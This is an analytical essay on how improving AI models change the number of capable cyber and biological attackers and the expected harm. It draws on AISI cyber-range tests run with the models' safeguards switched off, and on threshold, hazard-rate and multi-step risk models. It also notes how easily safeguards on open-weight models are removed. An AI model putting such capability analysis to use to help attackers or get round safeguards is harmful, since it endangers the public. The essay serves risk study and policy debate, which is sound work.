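The newest results show a sharper jump. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported tests on a harder range with stronger security and no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The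 UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

A jump from no successes to all successes is about as steep as a test result can be. But the comparison may overstate the size of a single increment. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 in both Astra and Sol versions, so an old Sol and a new Astra may not be equivalent models from successive releases. Separate evidence suggests that some increments are unusually large. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability since early 2025.

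*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models were given only an objective and worked out new techniques themselves. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. On this network, differences in expertise or money would have mattered little among operators who relied wholly on the model.

Real networks would be harder to attack in some ways. The range had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack, and its software lacked the security updates issued since September. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But Zorz notes that a larger budget or a human steering the model could improve the models' results.

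AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. A customer using the public version would have to get around them, which takes some skill or persistence. Safeguards on an open-weight model are little obstacle. In July AISI found leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Schneier's claim that small open models are already as good as the best closed ones is therefore an overstatement.

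GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026, so with the same lag, an open-weight equivalent would arrive in the spring or early summer of 2027. AISI warned that its measurement doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the largest recent jumps. Cost would probably not stop many people. AISI estimated that a full-length run on the older range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

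### A test without attackers

None of these tests involved a population of attackers. Every run on a range has the same objective, so when a model succeeds in six runs out of ten, the results differ because of luck rather than attacker skill. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Anterola and colleagues use the 32-step range as the best public proxy for a model's hacking ability but don't treat it as a direct estimate of how often real cybercrime succeeds. Their calculation gives every type of attacker the same chance of passing a given phase, so it can't show how the benefits of AI differ between types.

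AISI has commissioned research on this gap. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) describes a study of how much AI helps less skilled people hack. Its premise is that researchers know little about how the growing risk is distributed among attackers below expert level.

The ranges therefore give a fairly good estimate of the threshold for a person who contributes only the objective and the money. It is unknown how many would-be attackers share that threshold. Some are skilled enough that they could have succeeded earlier. Others still could not profit from a break-in, because they would not know which company to attack or how to turn stolen data into money without getting caught.

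The results also provide little evidence about engineered diseases, where the argument about motive is strongest. Skilled hackers can make money from their attacks, so hacking already has many able attackers, and a jump in the number of unskilled people who can hack would add to them. Biological attacks have had very few able attackers, so a jump there could start from almost nothing. But a model can carry out a break-in entirely by computer, whereas Amodei's novice would still have to work through a laboratory process for weeks or months with an AI giving advice. Differences in patience and practical skill would therefore matter for longer in biology, even after a model could supply everything a virologist knows.

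## The case that counting capable attackers is the wrong measure

A third position is that the number of capable attackers is a poor guide to harm, even when it rises smoothly. One success may be enough for a disaster, a few strong attackers may cause most of the damage, and automated agents may let each person launch far more attacks. Each reason applies to only some kinds of harm, and only some of the reasons imply a steeper rise in overall risk.

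### When one success is enough

Suppose $n$ able attackers each have a yearly chance $p$ of success, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them succeeds in a given year is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-np}.$$

Let $p$ be 1 in 1,000. The chance of a disaster is then about 3% with 32 able attackers and about 74% with 1,350. These are the numbers of people per million with IQs of at least 160 and 145, as in the example of Yudkowsky's law. A disaster has gone from unlikely to likely, although more than 99.8% of people still can't cause one.

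Fraud works differently because its harms add up. If each successful fraud costs $10,000, 32 fraudsters with the same chance of success cause an expected loss of $320 a year, and 1,350 cause $13,500. The loss and the number of fraudsters both grow 42-fold, so counting fraudsters is a good way to track the loss.

The chance of at least one disaster grows only about 24-fold over the same range, less than the count does, but most of that rise happens very early. In a population of a million, the chance goes from 5% to 95% as the number of able people goes from about 50 to 3,000, which takes a fall of about 17 IQ points in the requirement. For the share of people who are able to go from 5% to 95%, the requirement has to fall by about 49 points, and that fall begins only after a disaster has become almost certain. The curve for the chance of disaster is therefore about three times as steep as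 the curve for the count. Even so, the rise would take more than one or two capability increments unless each new model lowered the requirement by many points.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) applied the same formula to technologies that could end civilisation. Because the first use would end civilisation, the median survival time is about $0.7/(np)$ years. Sotos counted about 180,000 people who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques over eight years, and used them as a stand-in for the number who could exploit some future genetic technique. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a civilisation-ending plague, the median survival time would be 3.8 years. The count is probably far too high, because Sotos's own definition of $n$ includes only people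 who could both make the weapon and deliver it, and publishing papers is weak evidence of either ability.

The result also depends on the assumption that attackers succeed or fail independently. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the method everyone relies on doesn't work at all, and otherwise each attacker has a 1 in 500 chance of success. The average chance per attacker is still 1 in 1,000, but with 1,350 attackers the chance of a disaster is about 47% instead of 74%. Sotos points out that unequal chances among attackers, by contrast, make a disaster more likely for a given average, and that if one attacker is certain to succeed, the others don't affect the risk.

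### Estimating deaths instead

Published estimates for biological attacks are far below 74%. In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) considers AI that enables a further 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. Righetti concludes that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would add 12,000 expected deaths a year.

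At chances this low, the formula is almost linear, so doubling the number of equally competent attackers almost exactly doubles the risk. A second epidemic would also be about as bad as the first, so expected deaths add up much as fraud losses do. For harms of this size, the strongest reason to look beyond the number of capable attackers is that it leaves out how many people each successful attack would kill.

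Ryan Greenblatt's post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the source of the estimate of 100,000 deaths a year, shows how much this matters. Greenblatt's added yearly chance of a pandemic is well below Righetti's 0.85 percentage points, but the estimated death toll is about eight times as high. Righetti's figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, while Greenblatt has in mind pandemics like COVID-19, which are about twenty times as deadly. They are considering different scenarios, so they don't necessarily disagree, but two people could agree on the number of able attackers and still differ this much about the harm.

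Greenblatt's numbers also fall short of the total of 100,000 expected deaths a year. A 0.1% annual chance of 30 million deaths gives an expected 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires either a chance nearer 0.3% or some pandemics much worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt does say that the estimate is quite uncertain and that pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare extreme cases account for much of the average.

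Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt thinks release is probably worthwhile, but describes it as "a large tax in blood" and declines to campaign for it. Greenblatt made the estimate in June 2025 and expected the toll to keep rising as models improved.

### Why many feasible attacks never happen

If a few strong attackers cause most harm, enabling many weak ones may add little. Most people take poor precautions online, and security researchers have long faced the related puzzle of why most of them come to no obvious harm in a given year.

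Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, explain this by the cost of attacking people in bulk. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into their bank account, but finding the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. An attack that works every time in a demonstration can therefore lose money on average when used against many people.

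Herley develops the argument in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*. A criminal has to choose a victim, break in and turn the access into money, and the average gain has to exceed the average cost of all three. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the criminal needs one attack in 20 to pay off. The criminal then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else, and such signs are rare. Getting the money out is also hard, because banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers. Herley cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners only $2.7 million.

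A model that enables thousands of people to break into computers therefore doesn't enable thousands to profit from it. Those who can profit will also compete for victims. *Small World*, an analysis of several attackers looking for victims in the same population, shows that together they always extract less than a single attacker could alone. For crimes committed for money, then, total harm should grow more slowly than the number of able attackers.

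Some evidence for this comes from the first year of ChatGPT, which made fluent phishing emails almost free. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, note that the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023. An industry group's count had been rising gradually but fell suddenly that March, which the group attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. The difficulty of writing emails was therefore probably not holding phishers back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that slow adoption is another possible explanation for the figures. The models of 2023 could also do much less of an attack than those of 2026.

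AI may also loosen the economic limits on attacks. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that criminals have had to choose between careful attacks on a few valuable victims and crude attacks on millions. A language model can read each victim's files and tailor the extortion, and it can look for flaws in obscure software that no human would bother to examine. In their test on half a million emails, a language model found about twice as many passwords as a conventional tool, with fewer false alarms, but it cost $60 to $100 rather than $1.50. They thought such attacks were still too expensive to be profitable in 2025 but would not stay so for long.

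If this argument is right, the important threshold is the point at which attacking a particular kind of victim costs less than it brings in. The attack is then profitable for everyone who can run the model, whatever their skill. But victims differ in wealth and protection, so criminals would probably attack the most profitable ones first and move on to the others later. Those differences could keep the rise in risk gradual even after attackers' skill had stopped mattering.

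Herley limits this argument to financially motivated crime, so it doesn't apply to attackers with other motives. Someone who wants to shut down hospitals, for example, doesn't need to make a profit or launder it.

### What concentration does to the curve

The curve can also be steeper if the most skilled attackers do most of the harm. Suppose each person in the mixed group of ten does twice the damage of the person ranked just below them in skill, so that damage runs from 1 unit to 512. If each model adds one point of help, the number of able attackers rises evenly over ten releases, but the first release brings half of the total harm and the first two bring three quarters.

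How much risk later releases add depends on whether strong attackers can already carry out the attack. If they can't, as may be true of a new kind of weapon, risk rises steeply as soon as AI enables the best of them, long before it helps novices. If they already can, as with ransomware, the steep rise is in the past, and models that enable weaker attackers add risk slowly. Strong attackers can still do more damage with AI than without it, but a count of capable attackers would not show this because it already included them.

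### Five tiers of attackers

Anterola and colleagues' model separates the number of attacks from the damage they do. For each kind of cyberattack $j$, it multiplies the yearly number of attempts $N_j$, the chance of success $P_j$ and the damage per success $h_j$:

$$E[H] = \sum_j N_j P_j h_j.$$

The sum covers ten kinds of attack across five tiers of attacker, from low-skilled criminals to those on the level of a nation state. The table gives the estimates for Claude Mythos Preview, assuming anyone could use it through a public service.

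| Tier | Typical attacks | Yearly harm without AI | Extra attempts due to AI | Usual success rate | Success rate of extra attempts | Extra yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing, common malware | $120bn | 15–20% | 10% | 12% | $26.4bn |
| 2 | Business email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $140bn | 10–15% | 17–20% | 20–30% | $23.3bn |
| 3 | Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150bn | 10% | 50% | 60% | $18.0bn |
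| 4 | Attacks through unknown flaws or suppliers | $60bn | 5% | 10–20% | 1% | $0.2bn |
| 5 | Attacks on critical infrastructure or whole countries | $30bn | 2% | 10% | 0.1–0.2% | $0.01bn |

The authors chose every parameter using their own judgement, for illustration. They set the figures for harm without AI to add up to $500 billion, an outside estimate for all cybercrime that could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They based the 60% success rate in tier 3 on Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in six of ten attempts on AISI's test range. They left out any help AI gives to defenders.

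On these numbers, the top two tiers do 18% of the damage without AI, despite making only about 3,300 of the roughly 103 million yearly attempts. Yet almost three quarters of the harm AI adds comes from the bottom two tiers, so enabling many weak attackers increases harm a lot. This is only weak evidence against the argument from concentration, because Anterola and colleagues say that the dominance of the lower tiers is a modelling choice.

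The low success rates in tiers 4 and 5 reflect an assumption that seems plausible: AI leads less skilled people to try elite attacks, and most of them fail. If these newcomers succeeded as often as established elite attackers, the extra harm in those two tiers would rise from about $0.25 billion to $3.6 billion, still only about 5% of the new total. The figure stays small because AI is also assumed to add very few attempts.

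The model's estimate of extra harm also rises gradually, even though the test results rose steeply. The estimate is $49.9 billion for an AI that never completes the test range, $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5, which completes two attacks in ten, and $67.9 billion for Mythos Preview, which completes six in ten. The total therefore rises by only about a third across that range of success rates. This is partly a result of the model's design, which keeps the number of extra attempts fixed while the AI improves.

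### More attacks from the same people

Anterola and colleagues warn that this may not last. If agents can attack without supervision, the number of attacks may come to depend on what AI can do rather than on how many people want to attack. One person could then launch orders of magnitude more attempts. Even with no new attackers, ten times as many extra attempts in tier 3 would raise the extra harm there from $18 billion to $180 billion.

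The same is true of the chance of at least one success. If each of $n$ attackers makes $m$ independent attempts, and $p$ is now the chance that one attempt succeeds, the exponent becomes $nmp$. So 32 people who each make 42 attempts are about as likely to succeed at least once as 1,350 people who each make one. A hacker could easily afford that many attempts. A successful run on AISI's hardest range typically cost $168, and at that price $100,000 would pay for about 600 runs.

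Nobody knows how far the volume of attacks will rise. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the effects of AI, and the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about the chance of success.

Extra attempts also matter much less if they are all alike. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, observes that today's mass attacks usually all succeed or all fail against a given target, because they repeat the same technique. AI agents might be inventive enough to make each attempt different. If a target has $k$ layers of defence, each of which fails with probability $f$, and attackers make $N$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one breach is

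$$1 - (1 - f^k)^N.$$

Lohn's main conclusion is reassuring. Ten layers that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of a breach at 0.1% against five attempts. By the same formula, about 16 more layers of that quality would keep the chance at 0.1% against five million attempts. But layers cost money and hinder the system's users, and a new layer helps this much only if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the old ones.

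The formula is just as sensitive in the other direction. If better AI raised each layer's failure rate from 43% to 50%, attackers would gain about as much as if they made five times as many attempts. A modest improvement in attack quality can therefore matter more than a large increase in the number of attackers, and it would help every attacker at once.

Automation almost certainly increases both the total number of successful hacking attacks and the expected harm from them. Both would also rise more steeply if unsupervised attacks became reliable within a release or two, because the number of attempts and the chance of each succeeding would increase together and multiply. Competition for the same victims would hold back some of the growth in crimes committed for money.

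Biology offers much less room for this, because each attempt still takes slow laboratory work. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to estimate the harm from biological attacks, but they point out that when an attack needs every stage to succeed, even greatly improving the stages that depend on information may not raise the overall chance of success much while the physical stages remain very likely to fail.

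## Which distributions of skill make the curve steep

When the skill required for an attack falls a little, the people who become able to carry it out are those who were just below the old requirement. How steeply total risk rises therefore depends on how many would-be attackers are at that level, as in the examples of the two groups of ten people, IQ and the rough count of biologists. Total risk here means the number of able attackers, although harm can grow faster or slower than that number.

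### Slope and growth rate

Let $M$ be the number of would-be attackers and $S(q)$ the share of them whose skill is at least $q$. If an attack requires skill $q$, then $M \times S(q)$ of them can carry it out. As the required skill falls, this number rises at the rate $M \times f(q)$, where $f(q)$ is the density of skill at $q$, or the share of would-be attackers per point of skill. The slope of the aggregate curve is therefore the number of would-be attackers per point of skill at the required level.

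Growth in percentage terms is this slope divided by the number of people who are already able:

$$r(q) = \frac{f(q)}{S(q)}.$$

Statisticians call this ratio the hazard rate. *Log-concave Probability and its Applications* (Bagnoli and Bergstrom, 2004) explains it using machines. A machine's hazard rate at a given age is the chance that it breaks down at that age if it has lasted that long. For attackers, skill takes the place of age, and the skill requirement moves from high to low.

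The table shows what happens with a million would-be attackers whose skill follows a bell curve. Required skill is in standard deviations above the mean.

| Required skill | Able attackers | Added since the row above | Growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | | |
| 3 | 1,350 | 1,318 | 43-fold |
| 2 | 22,750 | 21,400 | 17-fold |
| 1 | 158,700 | 135,950 | 7-fold |
| 0 | 500,000 | 341,300 | 3-fold |

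As in the IQ example, percentage growth is fastest at the start, and absolute growth is fastest near the middle. At the top of the table, lowering the requirement by a hundredth of a standard deviation raises the number of able attackers by 4.2%, or about one person. At the bottom, the same reduction raises it by 0.8%, or about 4,000 people.

This makes early growth a bad basis for forecasts. Someone who saw the number of able attackers rise from 32 to 1,350 and expected another 43-fold increase would predict about 57,500 in the next row, more than twice the real number. The same increase again would give 2.4 million, more than the whole population of would-be attackers.

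The slowdown also occurs with distributions other than the bell curve. Bagnoli and Bergstrom prove that the hazard rate rises with $q$ whenever the density is log-concave, which roughly means that it has a single hump and tails no fatter than an exponential distribution's. The uniform and logistic distributions also meet this condition. For all of these, percentage growth slows as AI lowers the required skill.

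They also prove that cutting off part of a log-concave distribution leaves it log-concave. This applies to Amodei's suggestion that experts rarely want to attack. Suppose nobody more than two standard deviations above the mean has the motive. The number of able attackers then stays at zero until the requirement falls to 2, and reaches about 135,900 when it falls to 1. The slow start that would have given early warning disappears, but the rest of the rise is almost as gradual as before.

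### Long tails

The exponential distribution is the borderline case. Its hazard rate is constant, so equal reductions in the required skill multiply the number of able attackers by the same factor. If each new model doubles that number, going from one able attacker to a million takes about 20 models. The last model then adds half of the million, and the last two add three quarters.

An exponential rise in the number of able attackers counts as steep if most of it falls within one or two increments. For the rise to be gradual, each model has to add less than about 41% to the number of able attackers. Even if the rise is steep, an observer tracking the growth rate would see nothing unusual, because the rate is constant.

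Some quantities have even longer tails. Economists often describe large fortunes with the Pareto distribution, in which the share of people at or above a level $x$ is $x^{-\beta}$ for $x \ge 1$. Its hazard rate is $\beta/x$, which rises as $x$ falls. If skill has this distribution, the share of people who meet the requirement grows by a larger percentage each time the requirement falls by the same amount. If each model instead cuts the requirement by the same percentage, the share grows by a constant percentage.

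The table follows a million would-be attackers with $\beta = 2$ through five releases, starting from a required skill of 100.

| Releases | Required skill, falling by 20 | Able attackers | Required skill, halving | Able attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 156 | 50 | 400 |
| 2 | 60 | 278 | 25 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 40 | 625 | 12.5 | 6,400 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,500 | 6.25 | 25,600 |
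| 5 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 3.13 | 102,400 |

With equal steps, the fifth release enables more than 99% of all would-be attackers at once. The standard deviation of this distribution is infinite because a few people have enormous skill, but 99.75% of the population lies between 1 and 20. A large standard deviation therefore doesn't guarantee a gradual rise, since most people can still be close together in skill.

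Which pair of columns is more realistic depends on what attackers lack. If they lack money, the halving columns are probably closer, since the cost of a given AI capability tends to fall by percentages rather than fixed amounts. If they lack expertise, "equal steps" has no meaning until someone chooses a scale, as with Bliss's doses of poison.

Toxicologists have also debated whether differences between individuals make the total curve straighter as well as wider. *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report* (White, Cote and colleagues, 2008) summarised a meeting of 17 experts on the effects of low doses of pollutants. Most of them favoured assuming that harm in a population rises in a straight line from the smallest dose, even if each person has a threshold. Their reasons included differences between people, existing disease and background exposure to other harmful substances.

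Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception*, replied that variability broadens the curve but doesn't make it straight. They argued that the factors that affect a person's sensitivity usually multiply. If one factor makes a threefold difference and another a fivefold one, together they make a fifteenfold difference. Many independent factors produce a lognormal distribution, a bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale.

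Rhomberg and colleagues are right about variability alone. The total curve follows the distribution of people's thresholds, so it is straight only where the thresholds are evenly spaced. The argument from background exposure is more interesting for AI misuse, because it assumes that some people are already on the verge of falling ill and that any extra dose will make a few of them ill. Hacking probably resembles this, since many people can already do it and many others almost can. There may be nobody on the verge of being able to engineer a pandemic, in which case a small improvement in AI would not enable anyone to do it.

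The lognormal distribution is also a reasonable guess for skill if speed, knowledge and money multiply one another's effects. Determining which shape is right requires evidence about real attackers.

### How many releases the rise takes

If skill follows a bell curve, able attackers go from 10% to 90% of the population as the required skill falls by 2.56 standard deviations. Dividing that distance by the size of a capability increment gives the number of releases the rise takes, which measures how steep the curve is. In the table, spread is the standard deviation of skill, measured in increments.

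| Spread | Increments from 10% to 90% able | Most that one model can enable | Most that two models can enable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.3 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 5.1 | 20% | 38% |
| 1 | 2.6 | 38% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 68% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 95% | over 99.9% |

If the spread is twice the size of an increment, the main part of the rise takes about five releases. If it is a quarter of an increment, the main part happens in one release, or in two if a release lands in the middle of it. The dividing line is a spread of about 1.5 increments, below which two well-placed models can enable more than half of all would-be attackers.

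Whether attackers vary a lot therefore depends on how big the steps in AI capability are. A population that looks varied to a criminologist could still vary little in skill compared with the gap between two models. An AI that helped weak attackers more than strong ones would also narrow the spread of effective ability and move the population down the table.

The test assumes equal increments, but real ones are probably unequal. Suppose the standard deviation of skill is two ordinary increments, which should give a gradual rise, but one model improves by three increments at once. If that model lowers the required skill from 4 standard deviations above the mean to 2.5, it enables only 0.6% of would-be attackers. If it arrives when the required skill is near the mean, it can enable 55% of them. A large jump in capability is therefore most dangerous when the required skill falls through the range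 where would-be attackers are most concentrated, which may happen long after models first become useful to any of them.

### Two clusters

The distribution of skill may have more than one peak. For example, a population might contain 100 experts with an average skill of 3 and a spread of 0.5, and 9,900 novices with an average skill of 0 and a spread of 0.3.

| Required skill | Able experts | Able novices | Total |
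|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 104 |
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 5,050 |

The total nearly doubles, then hardly changes, then grows almost 50-fold. Of the 10,000 would-be attackers, 80% become able to attack while the required skill falls by only about 0.8 points. The standard deviation of skill is 0.3 among the novices and about 0.43 in the whole population, because of the gap between experts and novices, but this extra variation doesn't slow the rise among the novices.

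The theorem about slowing growth doesn't apply here, because a density with two separate humps isn't log-concave. The number of able attackers is growing at about 1% per point when the required skill is 1.5, halfway between the clusters, and at more than 500% per point when the required skill has fallen to 0.5.

People could easily mistake the plateau between 2 and 1 for safety. Seeing that models are improving while the number of attackers has stopped growing, they might conclude that everyone who wants to attack already can, or that defences are keeping up. If either were true, further releases would be fairly safe. But lowering the requirement from 2 to 1 adds six attackers, and the release after that adds 4,946. A developer who asked only how much the first of these releases would add to existing risk would get an answer that was accurate and reassuring.

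We can't tell this plateau from a real ceiling by counting successful attacks. Counting failed attempts might help, because at a required skill of 1 almost 9,900 people still want to attack and can't. Tests with novices could also show how close a model is to giving them enough help to attack successfully. If novices get further with each model but still fail near the end, the plateau is probably temporary.

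The experts in this example give some warning, but too early to be much use. By the time the novices can carry out attacks, the authorities may have spent several releases getting used to about 100 attackers.

### Luck and the choice of target

So far, an attacker with enough skill always succeeds, and every target is equally hard. In reality, luck matters and targets differ. Let $e$ be an attacker's luck on a particular attempt and let the difficulty $d$ vary from target to target. The attempt succeeds when

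$$s + c + e \ge d.$$

If skill, luck and difficulty are independent and each follows a bell curve, their variances add. The spread that matters for the width test is then

$$\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2 + \sigma_d^2},$$

where the three terms are the variances of skill, luck and difficulty.

The skill of the novices above has a standard deviation of 0.3. If their luck has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the difficulty of their targets has one of 1.2, the combined standard deviation is 1.3. If each novice makes one attempt on a random target, AI help has to rise by about 3.3 points to take their success rate from 10% to 90%, compared with about 0.8 when only skill varies. The success rate therefore rises gradually even though the novices are nearly identical in skill.

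But attackers rarely choose targets at random. Someone who can find the easiest of 100 targets faces a difficulty about 3 points below average, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 instead of 1.2. Choosing targets therefore makes risk rise earlier and more steeply. Repeated attempts have a similar effect on luck, because the best of many tries varies less than a single try. So luck and varied targets probably smooth the curve most for attacks that are slow, expensive or hard to repeat. An AI agent that can try thousands of targets cheaply removes much of the smoothing.

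Also, the variances add only if each attacker's luck is independent. If everyone relies on the same tool and nobody knows in advance whether it will work, this shared uncertainty makes forecasts smoother without making the real curve smoother.

Suppose experts think the task's difficulty is equally likely to be any whole number from 8 to 17. In the uniform group of ten people, all with skill 5, the expected number of able attackers then rises by one with each point of AI help, just as gradually as in the mixed group. But all ten will actually become able at the same moment. A smooth forecast may therefore reflect the forecaster's uncertainty about when the jump will come. Averaging the guesses of several experts who each expect a jump at a different point also produces a misleadingly smooth curve.

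### When AI supplies only part of what is needed

An attacker may need expertise, money and patience all at once, which a single number for skill doesn't show. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that potential misusers face constraints that differ in kind as well as in degree, including limits on money, time, equipment and tacit knowledge (practical know-how that is rarely written down). The same information can therefore be dangerous in the hands of a rogue state but harmless in those of a would-be bioterrorist.

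If AI supplies only expertise, attackers still need their own money and patience. In a hypothetical population of a million would-be attackers, 10% have enough money and 20% have enough patience. If these traits are independent, only 2% have both, so the curve levels off at 20,000 able attackers, however good the model is.

This divides every number in the bell-curve table by 50, which lowers the curve but doesn't by itself make it more gradual. The rise towards the new ceiling takes as many releases as before.

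The traits may well be correlated. A group with money can hire experts, and a patient person has time to learn. If most of those with the money and patience already have the expertise, the curve levels off early and at a low level, because AI gives them little they didn't have.

The ceiling can also move. If equipment became cheap enough for 60% of would-be attackers to afford, the ceiling would rise from 20,000 people to 120,000, even if the model's expertise didn't improve. This could happen very quickly where good models were already available, because price would have been the only thing stopping the additional 100,000. A plateau caused by a missing resource is therefore about as unreliable as one caused by a gap between experts and novices.

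An attack also takes several steps. *Who Should We Fear More*, a mathematical model of biological risk, assumes that attackers' general capacity, or power, follows a power law, as in the Pareto distribution. It also assumes that the chance of passing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. In this model, an attack most likely comes from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

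In a simplified example, one strong actor has a 90% chance of passing each step, and 1,000 weak actors each have a 50% chance. Each actor makes one attempt.

| Steps | Expected successes, strong actor | Expected successes, weak actors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.001 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 15.6 | 16.2 |

If AI takes over the steps one at a time, each automated step at first raises total risk by about 11%, when nearly all the risk comes from the strong actor. By the end, each step almost doubles it. Total risk rises about fourfold as the number of steps left to the attacker falls from 20 to 12, and about 30-fold as it falls from 12 to 6. An estimate based on the early steps would therefore badly underestimate the effect of automating the later ones.

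In the same model, the hardest step is the main limit when steps differ in difficulty. An advance on that step, such as a laboratory procedure that almost no novice can do, could then cause most of the rise in risk by itself.

### Patience

Persistence works much like skill. A model that shortens an attack enables people who would have given up before finishing. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* builds its estimate of risk on this idea. It considers novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend at least two weeks on an attempt. The yearly risk is

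$$R = aD \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt,$$

where $a$ is the expected number of attempts per year, $D$ is the expected damage from a success, $p(t)$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time $t$ on it, and $f_T(t)$ is the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend.

The integral averages the chance of success over attackers with different amounts of patience. If an attack always succeeds after a fixed time and never before, the integral equals the share of attackers willing to spend that long. The calculation is the same as for the share of attackers with at least the required skill.

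Suppose that willingness follows an exponential distribution with a mean of four months, and that successive models halve the time needed.

| Time needed | Attempts that last long enough |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 0.25% |
| 12 months | 5% |
| 6 months | 22% |
| 3 months | 47% |

The first halving makes success 20 times as common and the third only about doubles it, although the third adds the most successes. In real attacks, the chance of success probably grows with time instead of jumping at a deadline, which would make the rise even more gradual.

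In this model, safeguards add to the time an attempt takes. If getting round an AI system's refusals adds six months to a six-month project, the share of attempts that last long enough drops from 22% back to 5%. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight system takes far less time, so they provide little of this protection.

The model assumes a fixed number of independent attempts each year. This simplification matters because many people who would never start a two-year project might start a three-month one, which would raise $a$ along with the integral. According to the safety case, some of its assumptions are false, but developers can make them all cautious. Here, that would mean setting $a$ high enough to include people who would try only if the attack were quick.

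### When one success helps the next attacker

One attacker's success can make attacks easier for others, for instance if the attacker publishes a tool or proves that a method works. Small differences between people can then determine whether almost everyone follows or almost nobody does.

In the classic example, from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), 100 people are in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but would riot alone, because everyone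 else would join only after at least two others had.

The ten attackers in the mixed group, the most varied in the example, otherwise become able one at a time. But if each success lowers the required skill by one point for everyone, this group also produces as steep a rise as the uniform one. When AI help reaches 2, the most skilled attacker succeeds. That lowers the requirement from 10 to 9, so the next attacker succeeds, and so on until all ten have done so.

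If the person with skill 9 had skill 8 instead, the chain would stop after one success, as in Granovetter's second crowd. But it would stop only until the next release added one more point of AI help, and then everyone else would succeed. A gap that ends a riot for good may only delay a chain of attacks while AI keeps improving.

Whether a chain starts depends on how many further attackers each success enables. Call this number $R$. It equals the drop in required skill caused by one success, multiplied by the number of would-be attackers per point of skill at the required level. When $R$ is below 1, the feedback multiplies the slope of the curve by

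$$\frac{1}{1 - R}.$$

If each success lowers the requirement by half a point, $R$ is 0.5 in the mixed group, and the number of able attackers rises about twice as fast as it otherwise would. Once $R$ reaches 1, each success enables at least one more, and the chain continues until the requirement falls to a skill level with fewer people near it. Chains are therefore most likely where the curve would be steepest even without them.

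If defenders instead learn from each attack and make the next one harder, $R$ is negative and the curve becomes flatter. In the mixed group, raising the requirement by half a point after each success would cut the slope by a third. Hacking probably has both kinds of feedback, since attackers share tools and companies share patches. The net effect depends on whether the tools or the patches spread faster.

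Granovetter also modeled a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation increases, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. The likely reason is that more variation puts more people at very low thresholds, until there are enough of them to bring in the majority. When attackers influence one another, a wider spread can therefore cause the jump that it would normally prevent.

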